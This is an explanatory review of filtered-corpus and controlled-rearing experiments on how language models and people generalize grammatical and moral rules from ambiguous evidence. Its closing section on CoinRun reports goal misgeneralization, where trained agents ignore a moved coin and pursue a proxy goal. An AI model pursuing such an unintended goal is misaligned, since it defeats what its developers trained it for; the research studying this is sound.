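# Filtered-corpus training and how language models generalize values

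## What filtered-corpus experiments are and what they can measure

Filtered-corpus training is a method for testing what a language model infers about cases missing from its training text. Researchers choose one kind of sentence, delete every example they can detect, train a new model on the remaining text, and then test it on the missing kind. Linguists developed the method to study how learners acquire grammar. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers ran similar experiments on norms and goals. They changed or left out training text relevant to some value and measured how the model acted in cases the text did not cover.

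*Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, 2024) illustrates the method with the sentence "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The verb agrees with the singular subject "sketch", but a learner that matched the verb to the closest noun, "lights", would produce "don't". Patil removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase like "of lights" modifies the subject. The remaining text still had plenty of singular subjects with singular verbs, and "a sketch of lights" could still appear as the object of a verb. A model trained on this text gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 74.2% of test pairs, compared with 81.3% for a model trained on the full text. Guessing would score 50%. The accuracy delta is the filtered model's score minus the full model's, here −7.1 points.

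### How a model turns text into probabilities

A typical language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start random. During pretraining, an algorithm called the optimizer goes through a large body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at each step, so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

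For the linguists' models, that is usually all the training there is, but developers of chat assistants continue with further stages. Many add midtraining, which trains the model on more documents, either selected or synthetic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, still by predicting the next word, until its replies resemble those in the examples. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the optimizer makes the preferred kind more likely.

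The linguists' models are also tiny by commercial standards. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses models with about 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. At that size, a team can retrain from scratch five times for each of 15 grammatical phenomena.

A model that gives a probability to each next word also gives one to a whole sentence, by multiplication:

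P(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × p(end | w₁ … wₙ)

Researchers use the probabilities a model assigns to texts to score minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. Patil counts a pair as correct when P(S₁) > P(S₂), where S₁ is the grammatical sentence. In the example above, both sentences begin with "A sketch of lights", so the probabilities of those words cancel. The comparison then depends on how probable "doesn't" and "don't" are after that beginning, and how probable the rest of the sentence is after each. Dai and colleagues also use a finer measure, the margin, which is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). It is positive when the model assigns S₁ the higher probability, and its size measures how strong that preference is.

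The pairing matters because raw probability is a poor guide to grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired." The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. A good pair matches vocabulary, length and plausibility as closely as possible, so that the remaining difference is mostly grammatical.

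### Inductive bias and learned prior

If the subject stands right next to its verb in every sentence of a training corpus, two rules fit the corpus perfectly: the verb agrees with its subject, or the verb agrees with the noun just before it. More text of the same sort would not distinguish them. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text of this kind and tested whether they preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" or the same sentence with "are". The models preferred "is", which agrees with the subject, "key".

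Both rules fit the data equally well, so that preference must come from inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when its training data fit both. Every learner has some inductive bias. Futrell and Mahowald compare asking what can be learned from data alone to asking how close a runner will get to the finish line without knowing where the runner started. Inductive bias is also different from limited capacity. A large network could represent either agreement rule, and Futrell and Mahowald point to evidence that more flexible networks lean more strongly toward simple hypotheses.

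The literature often uses "inductive bias" for two different things. One is the bias of an untrained network and its optimizer. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, list architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) among its sources. The other is the bias a network has acquired from earlier training when a later stage begins, which is better called a "learned prior". *Injecting structural hints* (2023), for instance, describes pretraining a network on a formal language with a single structural principle and then fine-tuning it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and calls the effect of the pretraining a structural inductive bias. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (2020), the bias is in the network's initial parameter values, which come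 from an earlier round of training on many languages.

The distinction affects how a model behaves. In a talk to the ILFC seminar, Warstadt (2023) summarized earlier work on ambiguous data, meaning data that two or more rules explain equally well. In that work, models trained from scratch usually adopted the surface rule (go by word order), while pretrained models fine-tuned on similar data usually adopted the linguistic one (go by sentence structure). That looks like a learned prior overriding the network's own bias. But Warstadt also noted that the pretraining text contains some sentences that fit only the linguistic rule, so the pretrained models may have learned the rule directly from those.

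Ahuja and colleagues' models still learned the structural rule without pretraining. The training task is probably part of the reason. Most earlier models trained from scratch learned to convert one sentence into another, while Ahuja and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next word. So the bias of an untrained transformer (the network design behind current language models) also depends on the training task.

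Each experimental design gets at a different part of this:

- Training from scratch on an artificial language comes closest to isolating the untrained network's bias, because the experimenter knows everything in the data. The price is realism. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) defends paying it, on the ground that any difference between two fully controlled languages supports a causal claim about where it came from.
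- Training from scratch on filtered natural text tests the untrained bias together with whatever helpful sentences survive the filter. A success means that the two were enough between them. It does not divide the credit, although running two architectures on the same filtered text, as Patil did, can show whether their biases differ.
- Fine-tuning a pretrained model on ambiguous data mainly reveals the learned prior. To be sure of that, one has to vary the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning fixed.

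### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists took up these designs because of an old argument about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front, even though "did" comes earlier. Short sentences like "The man will leave" fit both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". Sentences that fit only the first rule are very rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, cite an estimate of under 0.1% of speech to children, and found 0.22% in their own count. Yet children consistently move the main auxiliary by about age four and a half.

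The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument generalizes from such cases, and Yang and colleagues set it out in five steps. A learner has to find the correct rule among many candidates. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and rules out only a minority of them. Children still reliably learn the correct rule. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do that. So children must have biases specific to language.

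Direct evidence for a grammatical pattern consists of examples of that pattern, such as questions with two auxiliaries. Examples of other patterns are indirect evidence if they help the learner get this one right. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, study English phrases like "a beautiful five days", where a singular article goes with a plural noun. A learner that had never seen this pattern might still infer it from "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single quantity. If indirect evidence is plentiful and a general learner can use it, a shortage of direct evidence does little to show that grammar is innate.

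For a long time nobody could test whether learning a language depends on particular kinds of input, because the experiment would mean raising children on edited speech. The nearest precedents are stories like the one Warstadt and Bowman retell, in which the emperor Frederick II had infants brought up without language to see which language they would speak. With a language model, an experimenter can remove a supposed advantage and test whether the model still acquires the knowledge thought to depend on it.

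Warstadt and Bowman argue that a success is more informative than a failure. If a model without the advantage learns the rule, and has no advantage of its own over a child, the advantage is unnecessary. If it fails, the cause may be the missing text or the model's lack of eyes, a body or a conversation partner. Even a success doesn't prove that children learn the rule, since they might be born with knowledge that they could also have learned. Yang and colleagues found mixed results. Models trained on 10 million words, about the low end of what a young child hears, generalized above chance on the classic phenomena but improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew.

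### Why remove data instead of testing a finished model

A language model that passes a grammar test may have inferred the rule, or it may have been trained on thousands of similar sentences. Correlating test scores with how often each construction occurs in the training text does not show which explanation is right, because frequent and rare constructions also differ in other ways.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, measured how badly such counting can mislead. They generated artificial languages with probabilistic automata, which emit strings of symbols by moving at random between states. One automaton produced either strings of a's or strings with an odd number of b's. Making the b-strings rarer also changed the average length of the strings in the corpus, so a poor score on b-strings had at least three possible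 causes: too few examples, the change in length, or the difficulty of the b-strings themselves.

The team then compared expected performance when a corpus happened to contain a certain number of target events, E[M | D ∈ 𝒫], with expected performance when the experimenters set that number themselves, E[M | do(D ∈ 𝒫)]. The first quantity over-represents automata that tend to produce such corpora. The two quantities differed in all three settings, and in one the trend reversed.

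A corpus filter reduces the number of target examples in the training data to as near zero as detection allows. It supports a causal claim only if little else changes. Deleting sentences also shrinks the corpus, so Misra and Mahowald repeated other text to keep the total constant. Their search could have missed some examples of the target phrase, so they added 300 examples of a scrambled version to test whether a few missed examples could explain the result, and found that they could not.

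Dai and colleagues used a matched random control. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 remaining sentences that a statistical estimate ranked as most helpful, and retrained from the same initial parameters with the same data order. They then did the same with 60,000 random sentences of equal length and similar word frequency. Removing the helpful sentences lowered performance by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing the random ones, a difference that loss of text alone cannot explain.

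Controlled rearing, as *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines it, means manipulating the data while holding the model constant. Filtered-corpus training is the special case in which data is removed, though *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) treats the two terms as names for one line of research. The term "controlled rearing" comes from work with animals. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) describe chicks that spent their first week seeing a single object from a narrow range of angles and then recognized it from new angles 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. Deprivation studies have had mixed results. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that macaques reared without seeing faces lacked the brain's face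 regions, while *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques reared without faces still preferred looking at them.

### The same question about values

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on conversations in which users ask for help deceiving a customer and the assistant always declines. None of the conversations involves deceiving a regulator or the company itself. The examples fit "do not help anyone deceive" and "protect customers" equally well. What determines how the model behaves in situations that are missing from its training data?

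The possible explanations are the same as for grammar. Other conversations in the fine-tuning set may act as indirect evidence. The prior learned in pretraining may favour one interpretation of the refusals, and the untrained network's bias may have shaped that prior. If the learned prior has the most influence, developers who want a different generalization may have to change the pretraining data, and adding another thousand refusals about customers would do little.

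Parts of the method are harder to apply to values. English speakers agree that "doesn't" is correct, so accuracy has a clear meaning, but people disagree about many norms, so an experimenter has to specify which generalization is intended. A minimal pair measures which of two texts a model assigns a higher probability, which may not match what the model does when carrying out a task. Warstadt's caveat also applies more strongly here. Ordinary pretraining text discusses lying to regulators at length, so the model still encounters the situation in pretraining if only the fine-tuning data is filtered.

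## How people extend norms to cases they were never taught, 2007–2021

From about 2000, some philosophers and psychologists applied the linguists' poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to morality. John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser held that children draw moral distinctions nobody has taught them, so part of morality must be innate. They called the innate part a universal moral grammar. *Mentalist theory of ethics and law*, a later defence of the approach, describes it as a set of principles that generate moral judgments, belong specifically to moral thinking and are the same across the human species.

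### The case for a universal moral grammar

Children get little explicit moral instruction, and what they get is vague. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly and, when they did, usually said "no!" or "don't!". Outside the law, people hardly ever spell out a rule's full scope. Yet three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules and can learn a new one from a single example.

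According to nativists, every normal child ends up knowing a long list of moral rules and principles. The list includes prohibitions on murder, assault, theft and fraud, and excuses such as self-defence, duress and honest mistake. It also includes the duty to rescue, the ban on unreasonable risks and the principle of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is merely foreseen. May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates double effect by contrasting making a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, with making a classmate cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Few parents teach that distinction, so nativists conclude that the principles behind it are innate.

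*Is morality innate* accepts that people everywhere seem to have moral rules but finds the evidence for innateness unconvincing. To do more than doubt nativism, its opponents had to explain how a child could learn such distinctions from so little evidence. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offered an explanation based on statistical inference in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), and Nichols developed it into a general theory in *Rational rules* (2021).

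### The size principle

May explains the central idea with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but that exact series is about 460 times as probable with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one, because the six-sided die spreads its probability over fewer outcomes.

Nichols saw that moral rules can nest in the same way. An act-based rule forbids people to bring about some outcome, and an outcome-based rule also forbids them to let it happen. Anyone who breaks the act-based rule also breaks the outcome-based one, so a child who only sees people scolded for acts has evidence that fits both rules.

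A child at a nursery might see the teacher scold other children for opening the garden gate. The rule could be act-based ("don't open the gate") or outcome-based ("don't let the gate stand open"). If there are 4 ways to open the gate and 8 ways to leave it open when one could have shut it, the act-based rule covers 4 cases and the outcome-based rule covers all 12.

If each scolding is a random draw from the cases that the true rule h forbids, each case has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of cases the rule covers. The likelihood of n independent examples is therefore (1/|h|)ⁿ. For a child who starts out thinking the two rules equally probable, the numbers are:

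| Scoldings for opening the gate | Likelihood under the act-based rule | Likelihood under the outcome-based rule | Probability that the rule is act-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/144 | 90% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/1,728 | 96% |

This is the size principle. The smallest rule that fits the examples gains the most support, and its advantage grows exponentially with n. Even a child who initially thought the outcome-based rule nine times as probable as the act-based rule would give the act-based rule a probability of 75% after three scoldings. But if the teacher scolds a child even once for walking past the open gate, the act-based rule is ruled out, because it gives that case a probability of zero.

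The calculation depends on how the examples arise. *The Number Game & the Size Principle* calls the assumption that they come from the rule itself "strong sampling". A real teacher may scold whatever she notices, and she is more likely to notice a child opening a gate than a child failing to shut one. In that case, the lack of scolding for omissions is much weaker evidence about the rule.

### Learning to expect act-based rules

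In the 2016 experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants who saw examples of acts that caused some outcome extended the rule to other acts with such outcomes, but they applied it to failures to prevent those outcomes only if the examples included such failures.

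Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single intentional violation. The size principle alone would predict slower learning, since one scolding in the gate example moves the child only from 50% to 75%. People seem to expect act-based rules before they see any evidence about the rule at hand.

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this expectation as an overhypothesis, whereas a nativist can say it is innate. The term "overhypothesis" comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and means a generalization about other generalizations. Someone who finds only white marbles in one bag and only black marbles in another will expect a third bag to hold a single colour too. After drawing one red marble from it, they will predict more red ones. In the same way, people who have learned hundreds of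 act-based rules may expect the next rule to be act-based.

Ayars and Nichols tested whether a little experience with other kinds of rule would shift the expectation:

- In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three outcome-based ones, and then had to work out a new rule. Those who had learned outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.
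- The second study compared people who had learned one outcome-based rule with people who had learned three. Three produced the stronger expectation that a new rule would be outcome-based.
- In the third, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict-liability laws, which apply even to accidents. Those who read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

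So three rules are enough to change what adults expect of a fourth. This result fits the idea that they learned the original expectation too, but doesn't prove it, because evidence could also change an innate expectation.

### A test that varies the size of the rule

The 2017 studies changed what participants expected but not the size of the candidate rules. Partington and colleagues varied size directly, though for a different kind of scope, namely whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as rule-breakers. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the population, depending on the condition.

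Under the size principle, four violations by members of a small minority are strong evidence that the rule applies only to that minority. When the violators' group made up 20% of the island, participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group 28% of the time. This rose to 39% when the violators' group was half the island and 48% when it was 80%. Both groups behaved the same way throughout, so a general tendency to treat group habits as group rules cannot explain the trend.

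The formula's predictions are far from participants' answers, though. With equal prior probabilities, it puts the probability that the rule applies to everyone at about 0.2%, 6% and 29% in those three conditions. Careless answering can't explain the whole gap, since participants applied the rule to the violators' own group about 90% of the time. Partington and colleagues' own model also showed that people prefer inclusive rules more than an unbiased learner would.

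The results for children fit the theory less well. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. The theory is meant to explain how young children learn, but the youngest children tested did not make the judgments it predicts.

### What people assume about acts no rule mentions

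Most possible actions fall under no stated rule. A learner can assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, which Mikhail calls the principle of natural liberty, or that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, which is residual prohibition. Mikhail regards the default toward liberty as part of the innate moral grammar. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, argue that people can infer either default from which rules a helpful teacher chooses to mention. If mice may go almost anywhere on a farm, the quickest way to teach this is to list the barns they must avoid, and if they may go almost nowhere, to list the barns they may enter.

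Nichols and Gaus found that people trained only on prohibitions assumed that other acts were permitted, and people trained only on permissions assumed that other acts were forbidden. Mikhail and Nichols, who disagree about where such defaults come from, later worked on a replication together. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book containing only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Participants then rated whether a mouse called Marky could, must or must not visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. These were the average ratings, with 40 people in each group:

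| The two rules | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Switching from permissions to prohibitions has a very large effect. However, the inference is easy in the story because participants know that the book contains only two rules, whereas a child at home never learns that the list of rules is complete.

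Nichols and Gaus found that people who had learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that other acts were permitted, though less so when the new act could cause harm. People therefore bring some preference for liberty to the rules a teacher chooses, and they consider an act's possible effects as well as the rules' wording.

Stegall and colleagues also tested children aged four to six, and reported results from 103 of them before data collection was complete. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said the green barn was okay. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not, which falls just short of statistical significance. The children differed from adults when the rules were obligations: 23 of 33 thought a mouse who had to visit two barns was not allowed in a third, while adults tended to think it was allowed. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may confuse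 what one ought to do with what one can do. They also suggest that the adults' answers may reflect Western individualism, and that adults in cultures with stricter norms might answer more like the children.

### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Nativists object that Nichols's learner starts with too much. The child at the gate already has the concepts of agent, cause, intention and wrongness, and already has both candidate rules in mind. The child uses the size principle only to choose between them. Nichols admits that he takes such concepts as given.

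In the gate example, the result depends heavily on which candidate rules are considered. Consider a third rule, which forbids only the three acts the teacher has scolded. It covers 3 cases, so its likelihood is (1/3)³, or 1/27, which is higher than the act-based rule's 1/64. Under the size principle alone, this useless rule would therefore beat the act-based rule, and so could "don't open the gate on weekdays" if all the scoldings happened on weekdays. Such rules have to be excluded, or made improbable from the start, by something other than the size principle. The result also depends on how cases are counted. If there were only one way of leaving the gate open instead of eight, three scoldings would raise the probability of the act-based rule to just 66%.

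That doesn't settle the dispute in the nativists' favour, because every learner starts with some inductive bias. Amy Perfors, quoted in *Rationalism empiricism and nativism 2* (2014), would ask instead how large a model's set of candidates is and how strong or inflexible its prior is. Ayars and Nichols's results suggest that adults, at least, have a flexible prior. They don't show whether the distinction between doing and allowing comes from general thinking about causes or from something specific to morality.

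Nativists also point out that they never called learning these rules impossible, only improbable given what children hear. Experiments on adults who already know thousands of rules can't show how a child gets the first ones. May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face, that would be evidence against Nichols.

The rules in the experiments are also simple. To apply a duty to rescue or a ban on negligence, people have to compare what someone did with what they could have done, and the studies of ribbons and barns don't test that. May, who is sympathetic to Nichols, adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The theory allows for such rules if children get evidence of them, but someone would have to show that children get that evidence.

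There is also some evidence from language learning that people don't follow the size principle. In an artificial-language experiment, *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* compared two patterns that it describes as allowing equal numbers of strings. Participants still learned one of them better, which suggests that how noticeable a pattern is can matter more than how many cases it covers.

Other critics think Nichols makes moral learning too passive. May argues that people learn some exceptions from experience, as when they find that a white lie does little harm. Attitudes to gay people in the United States changed within a few decades across age groups and religious denominations, and May doubts that new examples of rule violations caused this. More often, people found that they loved a gay child or friend while condemning other gay people, and they resolved the inconsistency.

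*Learning social rules* agrees that narrow generalization is sensible for arbitrary rules but argues that moral rules should not be arbitrary. A person who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, as legislators do when they close a loophole. For example, a teacher may have scolded children only for opening the nursery gate, but a child who understands that the gate keeps toddlers off a road has a reason to shut it, no matter who opened it.

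## Training on data that fits two rules or two goals, 2018–2022

The scoldings at the nursery gate fit two rules, and only a case where those rules disagree could show which one a child had inferred. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers set up the same situation for neural networks, first with grammatical rules and then with goals. The design has four steps:

1. Choose two rules that give the same answer in some cases and different answers in others.
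2. Train a model only on cases where the rules agree.
3. Test it on new cases of that kind, to check that it has learned the task.
4. Test it on cases where the rules disagree, and see which rule its answers follow.

A useful control is to train the same kind of model on data that fit only one of the rules. If the model can't learn that rule even from such data, its use of the other rule reflects a lack of ability rather than a preference.

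### Moving the main auxiliary or the first one

An early test case was whether networks learn to form English questions by moving the main auxiliary or the first one. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) reported a first version of the experiment, and *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) expanded it to more than 3,500 trained networks.

They generated simple sentences from a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. The two rules produce the same question from "The newts do see my yak who does fly" but different questions from "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?", while moving the first gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" In training, the networks copied sentences of the second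 kind but never turned one into a question.

McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each new question because the networks often garbled the rest. That word was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 100% means that a network moved the main auxiliary, and a score near 0% means that it moved the first one.

Each model consisted of one network that read the sentence word by word and another that wrote the output. McCoy and colleagues varied the recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word. They also varied attention, which lets the writing network look back at earlier states of the reading network. Location-based attention chooses where to look without checking what is there, and content-based attention checks first. These are the median scores over 100 random starting points:

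| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These components have no obvious connection to grammar. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of their memory values. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count word positions. When they added the limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU with the same attention lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

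Two of the designs usually moved the main auxiliary, but that doesn't show a general preference for rules based on sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to change past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with the subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. On this task, every design in the table that learned the basic task scored 4% or less. Testing a model on a single pair of rules can therefore give a misleading picture of its bias.

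Only the tree network, whose computations followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, learned the structural rule on both tasks. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense, but 5% and 7% with incorrect trees. In a control where the question data fit only one rule, both the tree network and an ordinary GRU learned that rule perfectly, whichever it was. The tree network's result on data that fit both rules therefore reflected a preference.

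McCoy and colleagues also tested whether evidence for the structural rule in one task would lead a model to use it in the other. They trained a GRU on both tasks at once, with tense examples that fit only the structural rule, and its score on ambiguous questions rose from 1% to 9%. In the reverse direction, one version of the experiment raised the tense score from 4% to 99%. However, the question data in that version happened to include sentences with the kind of verb agreement that the tense test measured, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that the apparent transfer was probably spurious.

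### When transformers learn the structural rule

McCoy and colleagues suggested that human-like generalization might require networks with syntactic structure built in, at least when they learn from text alone. Early results with transformers seemed to support this. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers had a median first-word accuracy of 0.03% on the question task, with almost no variation between random starting points.

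*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) overturned that result by training networks for longer. Earlier teams had stopped once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps, and average accuracy on the questions that separate the rules rose from under 40% to a little under 90%. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often.

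Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, confirmed that the training task also matters. Of the five tasks they compared, only next-word prediction led consistently to the structural rule. A model trained to convert sentences is corrected only on its output, while a next-word model also has to predict the words of the original sentence. Ahuja and colleagues argue that a structural grammar is often the simplest description of all that text. In one case, they calculated that a word-order grammar explained the data better, and the transformers did not learn the structural rule. They retrained a GRU to predict every word, and it too learned to move the main auxiliary, without built-in trees.

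A model that follows one rule can still contain a smaller network that follows the other. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that scored 30% on the separating questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They changed no other parameters. Switching off one set of heads left a network that scored 100%, and switching off another left one that scored 0% but still handled familiar questions perfectly. They could find both networks through most of training, even as the full model came to follow the structural rule. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a network that followed the word-order rule.

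Part of the transformers' apparent bias toward the structural rule came from the sentences they were trained to copy. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) removed the copying examples in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". None of the 50 training runs then learned the structural rule. When all the copied sentences were of this kind, most runs learned it. These examples were indirect evidence for the rule, because copying a sentence does not show which auxiliary to move in a question. In the tense task, the mixture of sentence types also changed which rule the models learned, even though every training example fit both rules.

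The 50 runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. With some mixtures of copied sentences, the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the questions that separated the two rules, while others kept swinging between the rules. All of them answered familiar questions perfectly, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 seeds per configuration and also studied a distribution with two peaks. An average over a few seeds can therefore be misleading. For example, the 76% that Ahuja and colleagues report for questions is the mean of five runs, some of which reached 100%.

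The variety of the copied sentences also affected what Qin and colleagues' models learned. With fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the models memorized those structures and did not extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably adopted a general rule. All of these experiments used artificial sentences. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that when models were trained on real speech to children, the rule they applied varied considerably with the auxiliaries in the sentence.

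### Pretraining and a few disambiguating examples

The studies above trained models from scratch. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same design to measure a prior learned in pretraining. They pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion words.

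They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" somewhere before "a". The model could sort the training sentences by either feature, but in the test sentences the two features conflicted. The team made 20 tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalized words. Their score is 1 if a model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it shows no preference.

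Before comparing preferences, Warstadt and colleagues checked whether models could learn each feature alone, and most could, even after little pretraining. On the ambiguous tasks, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it often used the surface ones. Models can thus represent a feature long before they tend to generalize by it.

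The team then replaced a small share of the training sentences with disambiguating examples, which fit the linguistic rule and contradict the surface one. The more pretraining a model had, the fewer it needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
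| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | the switch had already begun at 0% |

In one task, the public RoBERTa learned to rely on irregular past-tense verbs instead of capitalization with 10 disambiguating examples in 10,000. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 such examples to do so reliably.

The amount of text may not be the whole explanation, because the public model also trained on additional sources. The models' preference for surface features also varied by feature. They rarely sorted by sentence length but strongly favoured capitalization. If value generalization works similarly, the number of examples needed to correct an assistant will depend on its pretraining and on which two values its training data doesn't distinguish.

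### An agent that runs past the coin

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and an algorithm makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, but an agent that tries to reach the far right will collect it just as well.

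*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives this situation a formal definition. Let U be the intended goal, Ũ another goal and S the set of training situations. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S,

where Opt is the set of best possible policies, meaning ways of choosing actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal.

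They counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, while one that reached the end without the coin had pursued the wrong goal. Because an agent running right will touch many coins by accident, they also measured how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin, as a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for an agent that ignored coins. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

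Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It takes the agent's path τ and compares two explanations of it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The test compares two probabilities for the same path. The first, p_agt, is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing a goal R, averaged over possible goals with prior weights η. The second, p_dev, is its probability under a simple device d that responds to what is in front of it without pursuing a goal. If reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization. The team tried this on constructed paths in a small grid. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they happened upon a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the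 evidence for CoinRun is the outcome counts and the baseline.

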